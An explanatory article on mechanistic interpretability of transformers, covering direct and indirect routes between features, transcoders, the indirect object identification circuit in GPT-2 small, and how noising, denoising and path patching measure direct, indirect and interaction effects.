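# Direct and indirect causal routes between features in transformers, and what agreement between them shows about a circuit

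## By what routes can one feature affect another in a transformer?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how the numbers inside the network lead to those scores, and much of their published work is about circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the model's components, or of smaller units inside them, that researchers claim produces a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name.

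A claim about a circuit has to state which features affect which others, and this is difficult in a transformer. An early feature's output can reach a later feature directly, without passing through any other feature that the researcher is tracking, or indirectly, through dozens of intermediate features. Usually both happen on the same prompt, and the later feature receives only the total.

### One running vector

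At each token position the model holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a vector learned for that token in training, plus information about the token's position. Each layer in turn reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. A skip connection carries the stream past each layer unchanged, so the layer can only add to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as doing no processing of its own and says that all layers communicate through it. Most later circuit work has adopted this description.

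A transformer alternates attention layers with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and only heads move information from one token position to another. Each head has two separable parts, QK and OV. The QK part compares a query vector, computed at the current position, with key vectors from the current and earlier positions, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. These weights, called the attention pattern, determine how much the head takes from each position. The OV part determines what the head moves. It reads some directions of the residual stream at the source position and writes a transformed copy at the current one. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It passes the stream through thousands of simple non-linear units, called neurons, and adds their combined output back to the stream.

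Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream that reaches layer ten is the embedding plus the outputs of layers one to nine. A head in layer ten can read the output of layer two as easily as that of layer nine. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) starts from the same premise that any component's output can influence any later component, so the graph of possible connections links distant layers as well as neighbouring ones.

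Contributions to the residual stream don't fade by themselves. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear space by reading a direction and writing its negative. Even then, the original contribution stays in the sum, and a later component adds another that cancels it. A strong direct route can therefore have no visible effect when an indirect route from the same source cancels it.

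### Expanding the sum into paths

The smallest useful case has an input x₀ and two layers, f₁ and f₂:

x₁ = x₀ + f₁(x₀)

x₂ = x₁ + f₂(x₁) = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₀ + f₁(x₀))

If f₂ is linear, its term splits in two, and the output becomes a sum over four paths:

x₂ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₀) + f₂(f₁(x₀))

Two residual layers, f₁ and f₂, give four paths: one skips both layers, one enters only f₁, one enters only f₂, and one goes through f₁ and then f₂. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) worked out this "unraveled view" for image-recognition networks in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. A path either enters or skips each layer, so every added layer doubles the number of paths, and n layers give 2ⁿ. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, which give 2²⁴ paths, or nearly 17 million, not counting separate heads or token positions.

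Veit and colleagues also tested whether the paths matter separately by deleting single blocks from a trained 110-layer network. Deleting a block closes half of all paths, but accuracy hardly changed, except for a modest loss at the few blocks that shrink the image. When they deleted any one layer from VGG, an older design without skip connections, accuracy fell to chance. They concluded that the paths do not depend strongly on one another. However, they measured the overall accuracy of image classifiers, which is a coarse measure, and a particular feature may still depend heavily on one particular path.

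The four-way split requires f₂ to be linear, but real layers are not. Suppose f₂(z) = ReLU(z − 3), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and suppose that x₀ and f₁(x₀) both equal 2. Then f₂ outputs 0 when given either value alone, but 1 when given their sum, 4. That 1 can't be assigned to any single path, because it requires both contributions.

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derived a replacement for the four-way split when the layers are non-linear. They multiply each layer's output by a small factor and expand the whole network in powers of that factor. The term for a pair of layers is f₂′(x₀)·f₁(x₀), which is the derivative of the later layer at the original input, applied to the earlier layer's output. It uses a linear approximation to f₂ instead of the composition f₂(f₁(x₀)). Terms for three or more layers involve higher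 derivatives, and Dherin and Munn call them significantly harder to interpret. In the ReLU example, the derivative at x₀ = 2 is zero, so the pair term misses the output of 1 because an expansion around that point cannot capture the kink in ReLU. The picture of many parallel paths describes the wiring correctly, but it divides up the output exactly only when the layers have been made linear.

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers that have only attention layers. They recorded each head's attention pattern on a normal run and held it fixed, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. The output of a one-layer model then expands into a direct path from embedding to logits, which can only reflect which token tends to follow which, plus one term for each head. A two-layer model adds a term for each pair of heads in which the later head moves what the earlier one wrote. To measure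 the effect of these pair terms, the team ran a small two-layer model repeatedly with the recorded patterns and cut off paths beyond a given length. The pair terms had little marginal effect on the model's loss, but the team expected them to matter more in larger models.

### From layers to features

A whole layer is too big a unit for most explanations, and single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or learned units whose activity they take to stand for one interpretable property, such as "this is a Polish surname". A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activations as a sum of a few vectors from a very large dictionary. Each dictionary entry serves as a feature.

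Sparse autoencoders show what is present in the stream at some point but not how an MLP turned one set of features into the next. A feature before the MLP connects to a feature after it through a great many neurons, each with its own non-linearity, and the strength of the connection changes with every prompt. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), got round this with transcoders. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to imitate an MLP layer's output from its input:

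z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec·z + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input and z lists the feature activations, nearly all of them zero on any given token. Training penalises the squared difference between TC(x) and the true MLP output, and also penalises the sum of the activations to keep them sparse. Each feature has an encoder vector, which sets how strongly it responds to the stream, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder without knowing which was which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable.

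What it buys is a simple formula. Suppose feature s in an early layer and feature t in a later one sit at the same token position. Then s contributes

a_s × (d_s · e_t)

to the input of t, where a_s is the activation of s, d_s its decoder vector and e_t the encoder vector of t. The inner product d_s · e_t is the virtual weight between the two features. It depends only on learned weights, so it is the same on every prompt, and the activation is the only part that varies. Elhage and colleagues had already used the term for whole layers, where a virtual weight is the output matrix of one layer multiplied by the input matrix of another, however many layers lie between them.

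### Three routes, and a fourth through attention patterns

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, sorted the ways in which one feature influences another on a given prompt:

- **Residual-direct.** The source feature writes to the stream, skip connections carry its output upwards, and the target feature reads it. Source and target have to be at the same token position.
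- **Attention-direct.** The source feature writes to the stream, the OV part of one or more heads moves its output to another position, and the target reads it there.
- **Indirect.** The source changes one or more other features, and they change the target.

In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The virtual weight from a source feature to a target feature is then the inner product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of all the decoder vectors that the source writes before the target's layer. An attention-direct contribution is calculated in much the same way, but the head's OV matrix goes between the decoder and encoder vectors, and the head's attention weight from the source position to the target position scales the result. The contribution therefore varies with the attention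 pattern as well as with the source's activation. Both kinds of route are direct, meaning that no other feature lies on them.

One example includes all the routes. An 18-layer model completed the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. Features for Michael Jordan raised the basketball logit indirectly, through intermediate features for basketball, and also had direct connections to that logit. These direct connections must run through attention heads, because the name comes earlier in the prompt than the position where the answer is due, and skip connections alone cannot carry information between positions. Features for "sport" also raised the logits for basketball, football and other sports together.

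A large virtual weight is no proof that the model ever uses the route. Millions of features share a stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors overlap by accident, and two features that never fire on the same text can still have a strong connection on paper. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They took a feature that promotes the names of games and listed its strongest virtual weights; many led to features with no clear relation to games. Much more of the list made sense once they multiplied each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features fire together:

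V_st × E[a_s·a_t] / E[a_t]

where V_st is the virtual weight and E an average over a large body of text. They are frank that this is no full repair, since it also lifts some extremely small weights to prominence. The new ranking owes a lot to the firing statistics and correspondingly less to the weights.

None of the three routes covers a feature's effect on where a head attends. When a later head's QK part reads what a feature writes, the match scores change, and so does the attention pattern. The head then brings the target feature information from a different position, and that information need not come from the feature that caused the change. Elhage and colleagues distinguish Q-composition and K-composition, where earlier output alters a head's queries or keys, from V-composition, where it alters what the head moves. Their best-known example is the induction head, which continues repeated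 text by predicting B after "A B … A". An earlier head copies each token's identity one position forward, and the induction head's keys read that copy. When A appears again, the induction head attends to the position just after the first A, which contains B.

A feature can also affect another by changing an attention pattern. The path sums above do not cover this route, because an attention pattern multiplies the content that a head moves. A feature that changes the pattern therefore changes how much everything else sends through that head. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed, as Elhage and colleagues did, to keep the interactions between features linear, so their method omits this route.

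### Three features, and what counts as direct

One feature can affect another directly or through a third feature. For example, suppose feature A has an activation of 2 and connects directly to feature C with weight 0.5, so it contributes 1 to C. A also affects feature B, which computes ReLU(A − 1) = 1 and connects to C with weight 3, so B contributes 3. C receives 4 in total. Setting A to 0 removes the direct contribution and also reduces B to ReLU(−1) = 0, so C loses all 4. The direct route therefore accounts for a quarter of A's effect on C.

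The shares hold only when A is 2. If A drops to 1, B falls to its threshold and becomes inactive, so C receives 0.5. Halving A therefore removes seven eighths of its effect on C.

Now change nothing in the network and only change which features the researcher's graph contains.

| Nodes in the graph | Direct from A | Through B | From an error node |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | 3 | none |
| A and C, with B's computation inside the connection | 4 | none | none |
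| A and C, from a transcoder that failed to learn B | 1 | none | 3 |

The coarser graph in the middle row treats B as part of a connection, so the route through B counts as direct. This is reasonable as long as the reader knows about it. The bottom row has a more serious problem. Transcoders approximate MLPs imperfectly, so Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder's features fail to reproduce. Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones. C still receives the correct total of 4, but 3 of it comes from an error node, and nothing in the graph connects that 3 to A. Reading A's influence from the graph would therefore give 1, even though removing A reduces C's input by 4.

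Published studies differ in which routes they count as direct. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses attention heads as nodes, so a direct route may pass through skip connections and MLPs but not through another head. For Ameisen and colleagues, a direct route may pass through heads but not through another MLP feature. The same route can therefore be direct in one study and indirect in the other, and a report of a small direct effect means little unless the reader knows which graph it refers to.

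The choice of nodes also changes how long a route looks. A forum post, *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small’s Residual Stream*, describes a graph built from sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, one per layer. All information passes through every autoencoder, so no connection can skip a layer. On the prompt "Copyright (C", the graph showed chains of features with a single theme, such as being inside parentheses, repeated from layer to layer. Much of such a chain may just be a skip connection carrying a vector to later layers, which the graph shows as a series of causal steps. Ameisen and colleagues found something similar on a prompt about Copenhagen. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they got a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in layer 1. The collapsed path is easier to read, but they warn that it may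 hide step-by-step amplification that really happens in the original model.

Finer nodes are not automatically better, because they make the graph much larger. In the five models that Li and Subramani study, a graph of heads and MLP blocks has 234 to 1,188 nodes, while a graph of single MLP neurons has 229,376 to 350,208.

### The running example: indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small performs a grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. A simple rule for solving the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

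They score the model by the logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 generated prompts, a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases. Li and Subramani still included IOI among their six test tasks in 2026, on models much newer than GPT-2.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues propose contains 26 attention heads in seven groups:

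- **Previous Token Heads** copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it.
- **Duplicate Token Heads** act at the second "John", attend to the first one, and write a signal that the name has occurred before and where.
- **Induction Heads** also act at the second "John" but attend to the token after the first one, with the help of the Previous Token Heads, and write a similar signal.
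- **S-Inhibition Heads** act at the end of the prompt, read that signal from the second "John", and turn the attention of the Name Mover Heads away from "John".
- **Name Mover Heads** attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- **Negative Name Mover Heads** do the opposite and lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guess that they limit the cost of confident mistakes.
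- **Backup Name Mover Heads** normally do little of this copying, but take it over when an experimenter disables the Name Mover Heads.

If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, as the circuit implies, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred "John" in 23% of cases. With "John" in the inserted sentence instead, the model did slightly better than on the original prompts, so adding a sentence does not by itself explain the drop. They concede that someone could have thought of this attack without knowing the circuit.

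This task involves several kinds of route. The Name Mover Heads affect the logits directly. The Duplicate Token Heads act through V-composition, in which the S-Inhibition Heads read the Duplicate Token Heads' output and move it to the end of the prompt. The S-Inhibition Heads then affect the queries of the Name Mover Heads, so the choice between Mary and John depends on an attention pattern. A method that holds attention patterns fixed can show how "Mary" reaches the output, but cannot show why the model chose Mary over John.

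Wang and colleagues left MLPs out of the graph. When they disabled the MLPs one at a time, only the first layer's had much effect, but when they disabled all the later ones together, the model could no longer do the task. Some of the connections between heads in this circuit must therefore run through MLP computation that the circuit does not describe, just as the connection from A to C in the coarser graph runs through B without showing it.

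## What do "direct effect" and "indirect effect" measure, and can they be separated?

Circuit researchers distinguish "direct effect" from "indirect effect" in two ways, and the resulting measurements aren't interchangeable. One way is to change the prompt and measure how much of the resulting change in the output passes through a given component and how much goes around it. The other is to change the component's own output and measure how much of that change reaches the logits directly and how much reaches them by altering later components.

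A head can have a large indirect effect and a direct effect near zero. In the IOI circuit, part of the prompt's effect on the answer passes through the Previous Token Heads. But their output only helps once later heads have processed it, so their direct effect on the logits should be close to zero.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes component A's total effect on a later component B as the change in B when an experimenter sets A to a new value and lets everything else recompute. A's direct effect is the change in B when only the value that A passes to B is new, and all other components still receive the old one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) defines the indirect effect as the effect that travels along every path except the direct one. Wang and colleagues isolated the direct effects of attention heads by letting a head's altered output reach only the end of the residual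 stream, where the model computes the logits.

The input's effect is harder to divide, because the part that passes through a component and the part that goes around it can depend on each other.

### Patching in two directions

Researchers usually measure the input's effect by activation patching, which compares two prompts. The clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A suitable corrupted prompt is "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", which keeps the template but repeats no name and gives the model no reason to prefer Mary to John. The component of interest, called the mediator or M, could be one attention head. The procedure has four steps:

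1. Run the clean prompt, and record the output score (here the logit difference) and M's activation.
2. Do the same with the corrupted prompt.
3. Run one of the two prompts again, but overwrite M's activation with the value recorded on the other prompt. Let all later layers recompute.
4. Compare the score with that of the unpatched run on the same prompt.

Noising starts step 3 from the clean prompt and inserts M's corrupted activation, to see how much of the behaviour the model loses. Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and inserts M's clean activation, to see how much of it returns. The two often give different results, so they can't be treated as the same measurement.

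### Five quantities from four runs

Write a for the clean prompt, a′ for the corrupted prompt and Y for the output score. Y(a, M(a′)) is then the score on the clean prompt when M has its corrupted value. Two unpatched runs and two patched runs supply everything needed:

TE = Y(a) − Y(a′)

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

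The total effect (TE) is the whole difference made by changing the prompt. Denoising gives the pure indirect effect (PIE), and noising gives the natural indirect effect (NIE). The pure direct effect (PDE) is the effect of the clean prompt when M is held at its corrupted value, so the change travels only through the routes around M, together called its bypass. The interaction effect (INT) is NIE − PIE.

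Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that these add up as

TE = PIE + PDE + INT

You can check this by writing out the terms, most of which cancel. Noising counts all of INT as part of the mediator's effect, since NIE = PIE + INT, while denoising counts none of it. The algebra doesn't favour either choice, because INT is symmetric in M and its bypass. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, a paper on medical statistics, has the same four-term expression and interprets it as the change in the input's effect when the mediator moves from its baseline value to its active one. It is equally the change in the mediator's effect when the bypass moves.

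*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, treats the NIE as a measure of necessity and the PIE as a measure of sufficiency. Both depend on inserting an activation that M actually takes on some prompt. Wang and colleagues instead disabled heads by inserting an average over many three-name prompts. No input produces that average, so these knockouts define neither a PIE nor an INT, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out.

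### One name for two quantities

The term "natural indirect effect" comes from causal inference, where authors define it differently. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, held the input at its reference value and changed only the mediator. If the corrupted prompt is the reference, this is the PIE. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, started from the version that holds the input at its active value, which is the NIE as defined here, and split it into a "pure" indirect effect and a mediated interaction. Two papers could therefore correctly report different natural indirect effects for the same head on the same prompts. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* uses the less ambiguous labels "pure natural indirect effect" and "total natural indirect effect".

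Swapping the roles of the prompts causes the same confusion. If a researcher treats the three-name prompt as the clean one, the old NIE becomes the new PIE with its sign reversed. Pearl proved that the total effect of going from the reference to the new input equals the indirect effect of that change minus the direct effect of going back. In a linear model, the direct effect of going back has the same size as the original direct effect and the opposite sign, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, which they need not do in other models.

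### Three ways to combine two routes

Suppose M, its bypass B and the output all equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The total effect is then 1, but how it divides into direct and indirect effects depends on how later layers combine M and B.

| Output | Only M clean | Only B clean | PIE | NIE | PDE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (M + B)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
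| min(1, M + B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| M × B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the output is (M + B)/2, each route contributes half of the effect regardless of the other route's value. Noising and denoising therefore give the same result, and "half of the effect passes through M" is accurate.

With min(1, M + B), either route is enough by itself. Denoising M restores the whole output, so M looks like the entire mechanism. Noising M changes nothing because B is still there, so M looks irrelevant. A researcher who only ran noising experiments, one route at a time, would dismiss both routes, even though noising both together removes the output.

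The output M × B requires both routes. Noising either M or B destroys it, so each appears to carry 100% of the effect, but denoising either one alone recovers nothing. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a similar medical example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the proteins can attack the disease alone, so the drug's direct and indirect effects, measured from the untreated state, are both zero even though the drug works.

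Pearl's paper describes a similar patient, who takes aspirin if and only if treated, and for whom the treatment works only when aspirin is present. If aspirin is held at the patient's untreated level, which is zero, the treatment has no direct effect. If the patient gets aspirin in both conditions, the treatment has a direct effect. Pearl calls the first a natural direct effect, because the patient's untreated behaviour determines the aspirin level, and the second a controlled direct effect, because the experimenter picks the level. Similarly, in the table's last row, B's effect is 0 when M is 0 and 1 when M is 1, and INT is the difference.

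### The recanting witness

Causal inference researchers studied the problem of overlapping routes well before patching was used on transformers. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) asked when experiments can determine the effect that travels only along chosen paths. Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and AZT, the pneumonia and the antibiotics all affect survival.

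Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed at the level it would have had without AZT. Pneumonia affects survival directly and also determines antibiotic use, so it would need two values at once. The direct path to survival requires its severity with AZT, while the path through antibiotics requires its severity without AZT. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their testimony, because it must take conflicting values along different paths.

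No patient can both take and not take the drug, so we can't observe the two values together in any experiment. The proof uses two populations in which patients can be in state 0 or state 1. In one population, treatment reverses every patient's state, so a third go from 0 to 1 and two thirds go from 1 to 0. In the other, treatment moves one third from 1 to 0 and leaves everyone else unchanged. In both, two thirds of patients are in state 1 without treatment and one third with it, so no trial can distinguish the populations. But a path-specific effect with a recanting witness depends on each patient's combination of states with and without treatment, so it can differ between the two populations.

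*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) restates the result as an exact criterion. In a causal graph with no hidden variables, experiments and observations can determine a path-specific effect if and only if the chosen paths have no recanting witness. Avin and colleagues mention linear models as an exception.

The same pattern occurs at every layer of a transformer. The residual stream entering a layer feeds M, and the skip connection carries the same stream past M. Isolating the effect through M requires the stream to have its clean value where M reads it and its corrupted value where it bypasses M.

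Measurement is less of an obstacle in a transformer than in a clinical trial, because an experimenter can run both prompts through identical weights and splice the runs together. Denoising does this, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the PIE it yields is the path-specific effect through M with the bypass blocked. However, the measured effect through M may still depend on what the bypass carries, and splicing the runs doesn't remove that dependence.

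A researcher also can't avoid this by picking a mediator that has no bypass. Layers only add to the residual stream, so some of the input's effect can always travel past the mediator. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define an attention head's bypass as the stream entering the layer plus the output of the layer's other heads. An MLP's bypass is the stream that the skip connection carries around it. Treating a whole attention layer as one mediator removes the other heads from the bypass but leaves the skip connection.

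(The word "witness" has a different meaning in *Slaying the Hydra*, where Vaidyanathan and colleagues use it for a later component that they pin to its original value so that it can't compensate for a patch.)

### What makes the interaction large

Every mediator has a bypass, but the two need not interact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues worked out what the size of INT depends on. Let δ_M be the change in M's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in what the bypass carries. Let Ψ be the function the later layers apply to the residual stream to produce the output score.

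The four runs put the stream at four points: its corrupted value, that value plus δ_M, that value plus δ_B, and that value plus both. These are the corners of a parallelogram. The PIE is the change in Ψ along one of the sides in direction δ_M, and the NIE is the change along the opposite side. They differ only if Ψ responds differently to δ_M after the stream has moved by δ_B, and a second derivative measures how much that response changes. Adding up these second derivatives over the parallelogram gives an exact formula:

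INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. INT is therefore at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature of Ψ in that region.

For M × B, the mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere and both displacements are 1, so the formula gives INT = 1. For (M + B)/2, the second derivatives are zero, so INT is zero too. The formula doesn't apply to min(1, M + B), which has a kink, but the definition from four runs still gives −1. Transformers that use softmax, layer normalisation and smooth activation functions meet the smoothness condition, but the ReLU in a typical transcoder doesn't because it also has a kink.

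INT is zero when M or its bypass doesn't change between the prompts, or when the effects of the two changes add. It can also be zero by accident, because positive curvature in one part of the parallelogram can cancel negative curvature in another. So agreement between noising and denoising doesn't prove that the later layers are linear, even on that pair of prompts.

### How often noising and denoising disagree

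The displacements depend on the corrupted prompt, so a researcher's choice of corruption partly determines INT. To see how much this matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked model components by NIE, ranked them again by PIE, and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The November 2026 version of their paper has these results:

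| Setting | Rank correlation of NIE and PIE |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.996 |
| IOI, symmetric token replacement | 0.919 |
| IOI, three-name prompts | 0.509 |
| Lowest values in larger models | 0.15 and 0.10 |

For subject-verb agreement, which means choosing a verb form that fits the subject, the value is 0.996, so it hardly matters whether one patches by noising or denoising. At 0.10, the two methods would produce almost unrelated lists of important components for the same model and prompts.

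The two IOI rows differ only in the corruption. Symmetric token replacement swaps tokens for similar ones, and INT nearly disappears, but this agreement comes from hiding part of the circuit. Three-name prompts contain no repeated name, so they expose the heads that detect one. With symmetric token replacement, the NIE ranking leaves all four of the circuit's Induction Heads out of the top 26, including one that ranks second with three-name prompts. A small INT may just mean that a mechanism did little on the prompts used.

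These IOI figures are also averages over 1,000 prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the PIE across pairs was larger than the average PIE. The averages are precise because there are many pairs, but they are a poor guide to the effect on any single prompt.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured INT in models built with Tracr, a tool that compiles human-written programs into transformer weights, so each model's mechanism is known in advance. INT was negligible throughout 99 of the 129 programs, which confirms that a skip connection alone doesn't create an interaction. In the other 30, the effect of at least one component depended on its bypass, so a large INT is not a sign that a researcher has got the circuit wrong.

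### Adding up several components

A circuit claim usually involves many components, and here the interactions multiply. If an experimenter noises components A and B together, the loss is

NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

where xINT is the cross-interaction, which shows how much each component's NIE changes once the other is already gone. For min(1, M + B), the two NIEs are 0 and the cross-interaction is 1. For M × B, the NIEs are 1 and 1 and the cross-interaction is −1. (The signs are the reverse of INT's, which is easy to trip over: redundancy makes INT negative and xINT positive.) Larger sets need one such term for every subset of two or more components. A circuit of 26 heads has more than 67 million of them.

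Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a moderate cross-interaction in how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the next number should be above 41. Disabling the early MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and disabling MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Disabling both lowered it by 1.107, which exceeds the sum of the separate effects, 0.891, by a cross-interaction of 0.216. Each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other, so testing them one at a time understates their combined effect. The team disabled the MLPs by replacing their activations with an average over corrupted prompts. When they patched in activations from individual corrupted prompts instead, the cross-interaction was similar, at 0.194.

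### Which claims survive an interaction

The measurements are still correct when INT is non-zero. For example, giving a head its corrupted activation on the clean prompts can lower the logit difference by 1, while restoring the same head's clean activation on the corrupted prompts recovers nothing. If the NIE and PIE are both positive, we can still say that the head helps with the task, at least for the two states of the bypass that the experimenter tried.

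Claims about shares are harder to defend. "This head carries 40% of the effect" has no single meaning when INT is large, because the figure depends on how much of INT one credits to the head. A head that scores zero on one measure may still play a part. One can't add up separate NIEs to get the effect of the circuit, and a ranking made on one set of prompts may not hold for prompts where the bypass carries something else.

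Agreement between the NIE and PIE suggests that the component's contribution is roughly the same whichever of the two states the bypass is in. But it is weak evidence for the circuit as a whole, because both numbers rely on the same pair of prompts, output score and mediator, and a bad choice of any of these affects both.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues concluded that researchers should not try to remove INT. Reporting only the PIE removes it by definition, but heads that matter only in combination with others then drop out of the ranking, as M does in the M × B case. Reporting only the NIE instead lowers the rank of redundant heads. Any method guaranteed to control for INT would have to search through combinations of mediators, which is not feasible on current models.

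Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting INT as a result in its own right. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argued in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that what statisticians often treat as a nuisance can carry useful clinical information. In a language model, INT can indicate that a component's importance depends on the prompt, or that a ranking of single components will miss mechanisms that appear only when several are ablated together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that they could interpret the IOI values because Wang and colleagues had already grouped the heads by ablating them in combination. When a function is spread thinly over many components, INT mixes several relationships and is much harder to interpret.

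## How can an intervention test one route and leave the others alone?

Suppose an experimenter runs GPT-2 small on the prompt about Mary and John, overwrites the output of one S-Inhibition Head with its value from the three-name prompt, and sees the logit difference fall. The altered output may have reached the logits directly, changed the queries of the Name Mover Heads, or changed an MLP whose output later heads read. Activation patching recomputes everything after the patch, so it measures only the combined effect of these routes. To test a single route, the experimenter has to change the head's output along that route and keep the change from spreading along the others.

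### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for this purpose. The experimenter picks a sender, which is one attention head, and a receiver, which can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream. The method takes four runs:

1. Run the clean prompt and record every head's output.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the same things.
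3. Run the clean prompt with the sender's output set to its corrupted value. Freeze every other head at its clean output, but let the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute. Record the input that now arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with the sender back to normal. Insert the recorded input at the receiver, let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

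The other heads stay frozen in step 3, so the sender's change can't reach the receiver through them. In step 4, only the receiver gets the altered input, so the sender's change can affect the output only through the receiver.

Wang and colleagues used this method to trace the IOI circuit backwards from the logits. They first took the final residual stream as the receiver and tried each head as the sender. Patching the Name Mover Heads, which are 9.6 (head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero), 9.9 and 10.0, caused large drops in the logit difference. Patching the Negative Name Mover Heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raised it.

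Wang and colleagues next looked for what makes the Name Mover Heads attend to Mary. They chose these heads' query inputs as the receiver, because the values seemed only to carry the name to copy, and the keys at "Mary" come too early in the prompt to hold much information about the task. Four heads caused a significant drop when patched along this route (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, the S-Inhibition Heads). When all four were patched together, the Name Mover Heads attended less to Mary and more to the first John. This is good evidence for the route, because the intervention changed only the queries and the attention moved in the direction expected from the circuit.

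To test what the S-Inhibition Heads send, Wang and colleagues also built prompts that reverse the information about where the first "John" stands, or about which name occurs twice, and patched in the heads' outputs from those prompts. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99 with the position reversed, to 1.77 with the name reversed, and to −3.16 with both, so position matters more than the name. This experiment returned to patching whole outputs because path patching ignores interactions between heads of the same class. The figures therefore cover every route out of the S-Inhibition Heads, including any that bypass the Name Mover queries.

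Path patching isolates only the path from sender to receiver. Step 4 recomputes everything after the receiver, so the drop in the logit difference includes the effects of changes in any later heads. The MLPs between sender and receiver are also recomputed, so you can't tell from the result whether a signal travelled through skip connections alone or through several MLPs. A small result doesn't prove that the sender is irrelevant to the receiver, because step 3 blocks routes through other heads. For example, head 7.3 could affect a Name Mover Head through head 8.6.

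### Testing a whole set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. They copy each shared part of the network until every path has its own copy of the input. The two-layer network from earlier, x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₀ + f₁(x₀)), contains x₀ four times, so it becomes

output = x_a + f₁(x_b) + f₂(x_c + f₁(x_d))

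Setting x_d to the corrupted input changes only the path through both layers. The path through f₁ alone keeps its clean value because it has its own copy of f₁.

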